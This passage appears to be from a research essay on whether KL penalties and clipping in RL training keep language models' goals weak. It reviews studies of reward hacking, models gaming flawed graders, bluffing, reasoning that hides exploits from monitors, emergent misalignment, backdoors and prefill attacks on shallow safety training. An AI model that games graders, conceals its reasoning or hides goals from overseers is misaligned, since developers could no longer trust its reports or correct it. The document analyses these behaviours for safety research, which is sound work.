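A tight enough limit reduces exploitation. In the Mixtral experiment, GPT-3.5 preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one in 82% of comparisons. Past the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, policies closer to the starting policy also have higher gold scores.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a bound for a pass/fail grader. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient of reward minus the KL penalty, the objective never falls, so the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p) / β, where p is the starting pass rate and β is the penalty coefficient. The probability of an exploit can change by at most the square root of half the divergence.

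With typical coefficients, this bound is too loose to be useful. For a starting pass rate of 70% and β = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 3 nats, which doesn't limit the exploit's probability at all. Guaranteeing that this probability changes by at most 10 percentage points would require a β of about 15, and the policy could then learn very little.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no penalty of this kind can be guaranteed to reduce exploits while preserving correct answers. If the labels "correct" and "exploit" are swapped on every response the grader accepts, the grader's rewards, the reference model and the KL penalty stay the same, so training makes the same updates. An update that reduces exploits under the original labels therefore reduces correct answers under the swapped ones. The penalty can still help if the reference model mostly produces correct answers. When it doesn't, staying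 close to it can preserve a flaw, as happened when Li and colleagues added a penalty to their multiplication task.

### Exploits under automatic graders

Moya and colleagues tested a flawed grader on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace six digits according to a rule, which gives a 12-digit answer. The grader checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward for a wrong answer. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to solve the task, to copy the hint and to make other mistakes.

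The training runs used GRPO for 20 rounds with no KL penalty and at most one gradient step per batch, so ratio clipping could have almost no effect. The share of answers that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed this pattern, with only 320 sampled responses each.

Copying the hint and solving the task earned the same reward, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty would have kept their relative odds unchanged on each prompt. Copied hints and similar exploits rose from 56% of accepted answers at the start to 98% by the end. An effective penalty might well have reduced exploitation, but the model would still have been wrong much of the time. Moya and colleagues instead checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for true correctness and added a correction to training against the exploits. With this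 change, 95% of final answers were correct.

The kind of flaw in a grader also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which of ten features had determined each decision. One flawed grader checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to justify the decision, so it never penalised citing irrelevant ones.

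The model learned to cite nearly everything. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three had determined the decision. The flawed grader's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87. In ten repetitions with other software and settings, the flawed grader always led to a lower true score than exact grading did, but the gap was much smaller, and in three of the ten it was within noise.

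Another grader lacked one of the system's rules and got about 10% of all possible decisions wrong, but training on it did no measurable harm. The grader still ranked better explanations above worse ones in most comparisons. Arunkumar and colleagues used gradient clipping and took one on-policy step at a time, and their main description of the training method doesn't mention a KL penalty. Comparing the graders is therefore evidence about the effect of the reward, but it can't show how much a penalty would have helped.

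### Equal payoffs, opposite outcomes

In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), one reward function produced an honest model and another produced a bluffing one, even though both gave the same average reward at the start of training. The main task gives the model some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. Answering "derivable" scores 0.6 even without a valid proof, so when the goal doesn't follow, a model that bluffs with this answer always receives 0.6.

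To answer such a problem honestly, the model must say "underivable" and list everything that does follow. In the main comparison, this answer earned a reward of 0.737 if a checker accepted the list and zero otherwise. The starting model, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, produced a valid list in 77% of attempts, so an honest attempt earned about 0.57 on average, slightly less than a bluff.

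The alternative reward was a lottery that gave 0.737 for the honest answer with 77% probability, whether or not the list was valid. Bottman and Oblomkov trained four models with each reward for 160 steps and measured how often each model answered honestly on new problems.

| Run | Checker, lowest point | Checker, end | Lottery, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 85% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 68% | 1% |
| 3 | 48% | 78% | 0% |
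| 4 | 39% | 83% | 0% |

At first, both rewards favoured bluffing. The checker rewarded only valid lists, and the model got better at writing them. Its success rate rose to about 86%, raising the average reward for an honest attempt to 0.64, above the bluff's 0.6. Honesty recovers if this happens before honest attempts become too rare to sample. The lottery did not reward better lists, so bluffing kept earning more and replaced honest attempts.

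All these runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.001, in the form that GRPO uses. Despite the penalty, a model that had been honest about 99% of the time came to bluff almost always. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this under the lottery, because at such a low coefficient even a difference of 0.03 in average payoff multiplies the odds of bluffing by e³⁰. With the standard form of the penalty and β = 0.02, the same formula predicts that a model that starts at 99% honest would fall only to about 96%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not vary the coefficient, so whether a real run would stay there is unknown.

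The formula fails badly in another of their settings. There, a valid honest answer received a reward of 0.621, still more than a bluff, so the optimal policy at β = 0.001 would almost always give one. But invalid lists brought the average reward for an honest attempt down to 0.48, and all three runs with the checker at this setting collapsed to 0% honesty within 100 steps. Training reinforced bluffs because they received more reward on average at the time, and the policy stopped sampling honest answers before it learned to make them valid often enough to receive more.

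Similar collapses occurred on practical tasks with the same KL coefficient. Two code models judged whether programs contained bugs, and always received a reward for answering "correct", even when the program was buggy. When the reward for finding bugs was slightly below the threshold, the share of buggy programs they identified fell from about 65% to 0% in one model and 3% in the other. When that reward was much larger, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

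A model that bluffs may still represent the right answer internally. Before RL, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether a goal was derivable, and they did not refit it afterward. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe's scores still separated derivable from underivable problems well, although most underivable problems now scored on the "derivable" side of the original cutoff. The problems were of the same kind as those in training, so these results don't show whether a model that learned to bluff on them would be dishonest elsewhere.

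## Small changes in output and large changes in conduct

Bottman and Oblomkov tested their bluffing models only on problems like those in training. A KL penalty is likewise computed only on training prompts, and even there it measures changes in token probabilities regardless of the tokens' effects. A model can therefore stay close to its reference by this measure and still behave very differently in ways that matter.

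### Prompts outside the training data

Suppose a developer runs RL only on coding prompts. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the updates can also change how it answers medical questions. The KL penalty is computed only on the coding prompts, so it stays the same if the medical advice becomes dangerous, and nothing else in the objective penalizes the change.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GRPO's usual penalty, which is applied on the current task, prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old data. The paper also proves that KL divergence on an earlier task's own data limits how far performance on that task can fall. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that in supervised training, if the old model's predictions match the true probabilities on a task, the later rise in loss on that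 task equals the average KL(old ‖ new) on its data.

Measuring KL divergence on a set of prompts can thus show a lot about conduct on those prompts. By the square-root bound from the previous section, an average of 0.005 nats per response means that no behaviour's frequency on the set has changed by more than 5 percentage points. The bound doesn't apply to other prompts.

### One prompt in a thousand

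Rare training prompts have little effect on the average divergence. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain takes 13.8 nats, but if the change is confined to one prompt in a thousand, it adds only 0.014 nats per response to the average. With batches of 256 prompts, about 77% of batches would contain no such prompt and so would show no change.

How much the averaging matters depends on the kind of limit. A cap of 0.1 nats on the average divergence would leave room for seven such changes. A penalty with a fixed coefficient is more robust. If a behaviour appears only on one prompt in a thousand, its contributions to the average reward and to the penalty are both divided by a thousand, so its optimal rate on those prompts doesn't depend on how rare they are. The averaging is therefore mainly a problem for developers who cap the divergence, adjust β to hit a target, or use the average to detect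 changes.

### Words and consequences

Suppose a response contains 20 places where the reference model chooses evenly between two synonyms. If training makes the model always pick the first, the divergence is 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, although no reader would care about the change. If an agent's decision to delete a backup depends on a single token, raising the chance of deletion from 10% to 90% produces a divergence of only 1.8 nats, so the penalty is nearly eight times larger for the synonyms.

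*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports a related effect from experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained four open models with RL on hard programming problems whose tests the models could fool in three ways. The prompt described these exploits and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them at most of the KL coefficients tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). At 0.02, however, the models often described an honest attempt at the problem in their written reasoning, then submitted an exploit.

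In a follow-up, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three random seeds on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. In every run with the KL penalty, the reasoning matched the submitted code less often than without it. In a Qwen model, the two differed about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. Applying the penalty to the final code but not to the reasoning roughly halved the mismatch in Olmo.

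The researchers currently think these exploits were simple enough to use without written reasoning. Reasoning about them did not increase the reward, so the penalty pulled that part of the response back towards the reference model's usual text, while the reward kept the exploit in place. Because much of the text stayed close to the reference, the change in conduct was harder to notice.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

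Older work on refusals shows that a disposition can depend on a very small part of the output. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models, which were trained with a mixture of SFT and preference-based methods, with their pretrained base models. The Llama chat model began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

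The researchers measured the divergence between the chat and pretrained models at each token of harmful answers they supplied, and found that it was much larger in the first few tokens than later on. The pretrained models also behaved safely when their answers had to start with the opening words of a refusal. Pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

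Conversely, when the researchers started the Llama chat model's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, it produced harmful content in 42% of cases, and with 20 tokens in 56%. Safety training had mostly taught the model not to begin harmful answers and had done much less to change how it continued them.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples then raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. By the bound in the section on the KL penalty, a change this large can require a KL divergence of as little as 3.3 nats per response on these prompts, though the actual divergence may have been larger.

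Qi and colleagues prevented most of this by changing the fine-tuning objective to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens of each answer close to those of the original chat model, while leaving later tokens much freer. After training on the harmful examples, the constrained models gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. They learned harmless tasks, such as summarising conversations, almost as well as the unconstrained models. The limit worked because the researchers knew which tokens most affected whether the model gave a harmful answer, and a KL penalty that treats all tokens alike doesn't use that information.

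These models are old, and training can make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, and the success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42% to 2.8%. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, with a similar improvement between the 20th and 100th tokens.

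*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models also keep more of a safety disposition internally than their output suggests. When the researchers interrupted a harmful answer with the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, the model's activations at those tokens clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text. The distinction grew stronger further into the answer. Output probabilities can therefore understate a disposition as well as hide a change in one.

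### When narrow training changes broad conduct

Emergent misalignment is a change in conduct that spreads far beyond the training task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

That experiment used SFT, as did most of the work that followed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct advice did not.

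Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with RL. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers in four subjects, and found significant misalignment on unrelated questions in many of these runs. The misalignment was substantially stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. They had seen no such difference with SFT on GPT-4o, so they suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when a model trains on its own responses. That would fit the restraint from sampling described in the section on how far models move.

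In those RL runs, the researchers deliberately rewarded bad answers. Reward hacking is a more realistic case, but the RL results on it conflict. In 2025, Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit flaws in its own coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this and found some of the same effect, but not consistently. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced it independently in a simple open environment, with four or five RL runs per setting.

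In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) used RL to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, with no KL penalty to keep the models near a reference. Both became frequent reward hackers, including on some unfamiliar tasks. Even so, they scored about the same as before on tests of broader misconduct. The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers instead used SFT on bad examples.

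Golechha and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, so their runs are the most direct evidence on whether a KL penalty helps under RL. The table gives average misalignment scores for some of their most misaligned models.

| Model and prompt | KL coefficient | Average misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, main prompt | 0 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, main prompt | 0.02 | 4.3% |
| Olmo 32B, a more subtle hint | 0 | 8.6% |
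| Olmo 32B, the same hint | 0.1 | 4.4% |

The penalty made no visible difference to the smaller model. The larger model was about half as misaligned under the stronger penalty, but the scores compared were among the highest in a wide search, so selection may explain part of the gap. The larger model also learned the exploits faster with lower penalty coefficients, which is some evidence that a penalty can make such behaviour emerge more gradually.

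In the follow-up, models whose reasoning openly described the exploits were about three times as misaligned on other tests as models whose reasoning concealed them. Since the penalty encouraged concealment, it may have limited the spread of misconduct while making the exploits harder to monitor. Golechha and colleagues also warn that misleading reasoning could make misalignment harder to detect, in which case some of the apparent improvement isn't real.

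Measurements of emergent misalignment are generally fragile, so small differences between scores deserve little weight. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that the apparent cure was largely a side effect of differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual score changes substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

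### A KL penalty as a defence

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a KL penalty could stop misalignment from spreading beyond the training subject. The researchers used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, each with about 5,400 examples. The penalty had a coefficient of 0.1 and compared the model with its original version on the same harmful data. A language model then judged the trained models' answers to 24 general questions and to new questions from the training subject.

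| Training subject | General misalignment, no penalty | With penalty | Misalignment within the subject, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90% in every subject, although it applied only to the training prompts. So limiting how much a model changes on those prompts can restrain its conduct elsewhere, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Each figure comes from a single run, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar pattern.

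One likely reason is that the model learned less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually grows as the loss on the narrow training data falls. They varied the learning-rate schedule and found no run that learned the narrow task equally well with much less broad misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty also reduced misalignment within the subject, by 31% to 62%. But general misalignment fell by a much larger proportion, so the penalty may also have changed how the model generalised.

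Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that the protection is fragile and that misalignment spreads again after a little more training without the penalty. The penalty seems to have held back the broad change without removing whatever made it easy to learn.

The penalty can also block harmless learning because it is, in the paper's words, "agnostic to the type of behavior change". One experiment used an invented algebra task in which familiar symbols change their meaning, so that a plus sign might stand for a different operation. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On the version with normal symbols, accuracy was 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

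In a more realistic test, however, models trained with either method learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language that is rare in fine-tuning data, and the model trained with the penalty scored slightly higher (44.6% against 41.6%). The answers were extracts from a passage in the prompt, so the task may have required less change in the model's behavior than the altered algebra did. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often a penalty would obstruct real tasks.

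Their only RL experiment measured learning, not misalignment. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 66% of grade-school maths problems before training and 91% after GRPO without a KL penalty. It solved 88% with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, 78% with 0.3, and 61% with 1.0, which is less than before training. The evidence that a KL penalty strongly suppresses emergent misalignment therefore comes from SFT.

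### Choosing where to measure

A developer can also calculate the penalty on prompts from outside the training task. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues did this in *Selective Generalization* (2025), again with SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and applied a KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. They wanted a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well, to test whether training can change one habit alone.

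Of the seven methods compared, the KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned in general, ahead of more elaborate methods such as one that confines each weight update to directions considered safe. Mixing the same 300 examples into the training data made general alignment slightly worse. The KL penalty may have done better because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token, whereas imitation uses only the one token in the example.

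The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Some prompts asked it to confirm a user's answer, which was always right. The model became better at maths, but it also began to confirm wrong answers about maths, medicine and capital cities.

Using a KL penalty to preserve the behavior in examples of correcting users about capital cities gave promising results, though they varied widely between runs. A different method, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with the alignment examples, did best. Alignment examples about greatest common divisors reduced false agreement on that subject, but examples from more distant subjects did not.

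Even a broad set of ordinary prompts can miss a change in a model's conduct. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good conversational data. Models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the training task, the rate was 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for one trained on 90%.

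A second experiment trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved normally when someone mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. A misaligned model that was then trained on 10,000 good conversations also remained misaligned on prompts with coding cues.

All of these experiments used SFT, and Dubiński and colleagues did not measure KL divergence. But measuring it on the standard questions would not have shown how the model behaved when a cue appeared. A KL penalty computed on alignment data protects conduct on similar prompts, and the developer has to guess in advance which other prompts matter.

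### What a reference preserves

Most of these defences assume that the reference model behaves well. Kaczér and colleagues say they make this assumption. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reference model.

A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model's behavior, whether that behavior is good or bad. Suppose the reference is honest 99% of the time and flatters the user 1% of the time, and flattery earns 0.3 more reward. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is still honest 83% of the time. By the same formula, if the reference flatters 99% of the time and honesty earns 0.3 more, the optimal policy still flatters 83% of the time.

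The same applies to misconduct that earlier training introduced. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented documents describing reward hacks, and two of the four became significantly more misaligned before RL began. They then ran RL from these models without a KL penalty. A penalty would have used the fine-tuned models as its reference and pulled each policy towards them.

A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular cue, is even harder to remove. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training. If the cue never occurs in the training prompts, neither the reward nor the penalty applies to the behaviour. The model could keep the backdoor with a KL divergence of zero.

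### Old abilities and new dispositions

The best opposing evidence is Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL divergence on a new task predicts how much ability a model loses on quite different prompts. If dispositions behave the same way, a small divergence on training prompts would suggest that conduct elsewhere has changed little. But Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the mechanism, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

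Later studies found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and losses on other tasks, which accounts for about 27% of the variance. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation after training on one dataset and often a negative one after training on another. It had only six data points for each combination of model and task, so neither of its findings is firm.

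There are also reasons to expect abilities and dispositions to differ. Almost any large disturbance to a network makes it worse at maths, so we can infer something about lost ability from the size of a change without knowing its direction. Direction matters much more for a disposition, because an equally large change could make a model more honest or less. A model can also keep its abilities and use them differently. In the recipe experiment, GPT-4o was as accurate on a standard test of truthfulness after training as before, even though it now gave misaligned answers in conversations about the sea.

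The difference isn't absolute. Kaczér and colleagues think emergent misalignment is partly the forgetting of earlier safety training, and Azarbal and colleagues suggest something similar. To the extent they are right, a limit that reduces forgetting should also help a model keep its good dispositions. The SFT results with KL penalties are consistent with this.

A limit on divergence would do less to stop reward from adding a new disposition alongside the old ones, because the divergence that predicted forgetting barely rises when training adds new behaviour.

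## From limits on change to weak or gradual goals

The argument that these limits leave a model with only weak or slow-forming goals has four steps:

1. A pretrained model has no strong goals of its own.
2. Trust regions, clipping and KL penalties keep the trained policy close to the pretrained model in its output probabilities.
3. Models with similar output probabilities have similar dispositions.
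4. Reward therefore forms goals weakly, or slowly enough for developers to notice.

The first three statements, if true, would support the claim about weak goals. They don't settle whether developers would notice a goal in time, which depends on how fast it grows and what the developers measure.

### Prediction without goals

Some of the best support for the first premise comes from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who worries a lot about later stages of training. He argues that training a model purely to predict text should produce a predictor, not an agent. In early 2024 he put the chance that pretraining alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 5% to 10%. He lowered this to between 1% and 5% in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), because models had remained predictors through substantial scaling.

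Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic about AI overall, agrees on this point. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that a system trained to imitate people isn't ruthless by default, because the people it imitates aren't.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a model trained with RL need not seek reward, as the coin-collecting agent illustrated. That is a good reason not to assume that RL creates reward-seekers, although Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints increasingly followed what the models took to be the grader's preferences.

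The main weakness of the first premise is that a predictor without goals can still write as a character who has them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding a goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal, so it probably came from the pretraining text.

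A policy can write as a determined schemer with very little KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model would write this way in one of every 1,000 responses to some prompt, a policy that always does so needs a divergence of only 6.9 nats for the whole response. A policy can therefore behave as if it had strong goals while staying close, in KL divergence, to a model that has none.

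### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) tried to base a safety strategy on the idea that language models are predictors. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. The model treats a prompt as evidence, infers what kind of world would contain that text, and predicts what comes next. Conditioning a model means getting its predictions given such evidence.

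Some evidence is hard to put in a prompt, such as the fact that a text meets a certain standard. RL can supply it by rewarding texts that meet the standard. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a predictor conditioned on such evidence, rather than an agent. Its main theoretical support is Korbak and colleagues' result that the optimum under a KL penalty is a Bayesian update. If the hypothesis holds, reward selects among things the pretrained model already predicted and does not create goals.

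The hypothesis doesn't specify which prediction the reward selects. In the section *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". If both would write the same responses in training, they earn the same reward, and their relative odds stay the same as after pretraining.

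One reader objected that a faithful Bayesian update would need a much stronger KL penalty than developers use, and suggested that real penalties might amount to counting each example 50 times. If we read the reward as a log-probability, InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 does exactly this, since dividing by 0.02 is the same as multiplying by 50. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001 counts each example 1,000 times. Even counting 50 times makes a one-in-a-million behaviour practically certain when the evidence favours it by only two to one.

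The person who answered this objection under Hubinger and colleagues' post addressed a different problem. They conceded that RL approximates a Bayesian update only after enough steps to converge, and left the question of how quickly language models converge to future work. This seems to me the more serious gap for the hypothesis, because a run that stops early or gets stuck may not correspond to any conditional.

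Trained models also differ visibly from the Bayesian optimum. The optimum would keep the relative odds of equally rewarded responses unchanged, but RL often leaves a model stuck on one successful kind of response. In an example that Korbak and colleagues cite, a model was rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention was enough to earn the reward, but without a KL penalty the model learned to repeat the word as often as possible. Hubinger and colleagues treat this narrowing as a hint that RL may cause other, more worrying departures from prediction.

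They suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimated probability that a response has the desired property, or at least keeping the reward within fixed bounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, for instance, the bounds limit the update only loosely, because the optimum can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### Three reasons to stay close

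The second premise is that the limits keep a trained policy close to its starting point. An online discussion of Korbak's Bayesian account shows that researchers have wanted this closeness for different reasons, which require different limits.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, said that staying close to the original distribution felt like "more of a hack". He preferred to work out what we care about and optimise that. He valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and makes the policy change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

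Another participant, who shared the conditioning view, doubted that people will ever give good enough feedback on something as complex as whether a model is telling the truth. If they can't, staying close to existing text is an important protection against optimising for bad feedback. Korbak suggested that web text may already roughly match human preferences, so a reward model would need to be accurate only on text of that kind.

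Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the over-optimisation study, thought the choice of method hardly mattered as long as training changed the policy only a little. He said developers could remove the KL penalty entirely with well-tuned PPO, because PPO's limit on each update controls how fast the policy changes. Korbak agreed this was plausible and described clipping and early stopping as implicit KL penalties.

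Clipping alone doesn't limit the total change to the policy, because small steps accumulate, though early stopping does. Hilton's condition that the policy changes only a little is therefore essential, and a run like R1-Zero's, with 10,400 steps, probably doesn't meet it.

Christiano's second reason requires only a limit on how fast the policy changes, provided someone keeps improving the reward model. In RLVR the grader usually stays the same throughout the run, so slowing the policy's change doesn't help the grader catch up. Protection against permanently bad feedback requires a limit on the total change, such as a KL penalty, and many reasoning models have trained without one.

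The best remaining case for the second premise is that models that train on their own responses tend to change less than models that imitate supplied ones, even without a penalty, and this case doesn't depend on the limits. Lambert also reports that regularisation is becoming popular again as developers train models to use tools on a large scale. However, the newer methods target drift from the policy that generated the data, not from a fixed reference model, so they don't restore a limit on total change.

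### Characters learned in pretraining

The persona selection model is the most developed defence of the third premise, that similar outputs mean similar dispositions. On this account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the example's response to its prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, which would explain emergent misalignment.

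Some of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity down into separate features. An autoencoder fitted to a pretrained model typically still works on that model after post-training (the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining). One study they cite found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. In the GPT-4o models that Wang and colleagues made misaligned, the feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. If training mostly reuses existing parts, a trained model's dispositions should be recognisable versions of ones it already had.

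But the same account explains how models with very different dispositions can produce nearly identical outputs. In a technique called inoculation prompting, developers train a model on the same insecure code but change the prompts to ask for it explicitly. The model then doesn't become broadly misaligned, because writing insecure code on request is consistent with being helpful, while inserting it unasked suggests malice.

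Marks and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Either would pass the training, and a KL penalty on the responses would be the same for both if the wording were the same. Only the first involves a character who is willing to lie and might lie about other things.

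It is unclear how much the persona account predicts. If training on insecure code had not produced broad misalignment, defenders of the account could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. One reply is that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate because there was no apparent reason for them. Correct predictions made before the experiments would be more convincing than either argument.

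### Preferences outside the Assistant's lines

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only conditions a predictor, partly because of an experiment with coin flips.

The experimenters wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads means a dice-probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model was still more likely to write the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

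Post-training had therefore created a preference that affected text outside the Assistant's lines. The Assistant's traits may be leaking into everything the model writes, or the preference may belong to the underlying model. The test can't distinguish between these explanations or separate the effect of RL from that of fine-tuning. But it does show how little divergence a preference may need. If the starting model gave each side 50%, moving to the ratio of 88 to 1 takes only 0.63 nats.

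A goal could also form in the mechanism that chooses between characters, which Marks and colleagues call a "router". If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. Every passage would then sound like a character from pretraining, and no character would have the goal of keeping the user talking, but the system as a whole would behave as though it had that goal. An inspection of the Assistant's personality could miss this reward-driven goal.

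### When training gets longer

The case for weak goals is strongest if RL mainly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. Byrnes attributes the abilities of current language models almost entirely to pretraining, citing Yue and colleagues among others. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* lists among its topics the "thin layer" of consequentialism (choosing actions for their expected results) that comes from RLVR.

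Marks and colleagues report conflicting evidence on this. Language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes unlike those in their pretraining data, but small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. RL can create goal-directed behaviour without pretraining, since networks that began with random parameters have learned to play Go better than any human. Marks and colleagues expect much larger RL runs to provide more opportunities for agency that doesn't come from a persona. However, their impression, which isn't based on a measurement, is that their account didn't become less useful during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training.

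Hubinger thinks that a relatively small amount of RL brings out a persona the model already had, and that this still largely describes current training. He worries more about extensive training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Success at such tasks depends on acquiring resources and influence, so reward would favour agents that pursue them. In 2024 he gave this a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic. In late 2025 he still considered it the most concerning possibility, though developers had not yet encountered it in any serious form.

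Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and asked to develop science and technology as humanity did. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that errors would pile up unless ideas were tested by whether they work, and that after enough time this selection would dilute the influence of pretraining until almost none was left. He doubts that today's kind of language model could do this at all, and expects the danger to come from a different design.

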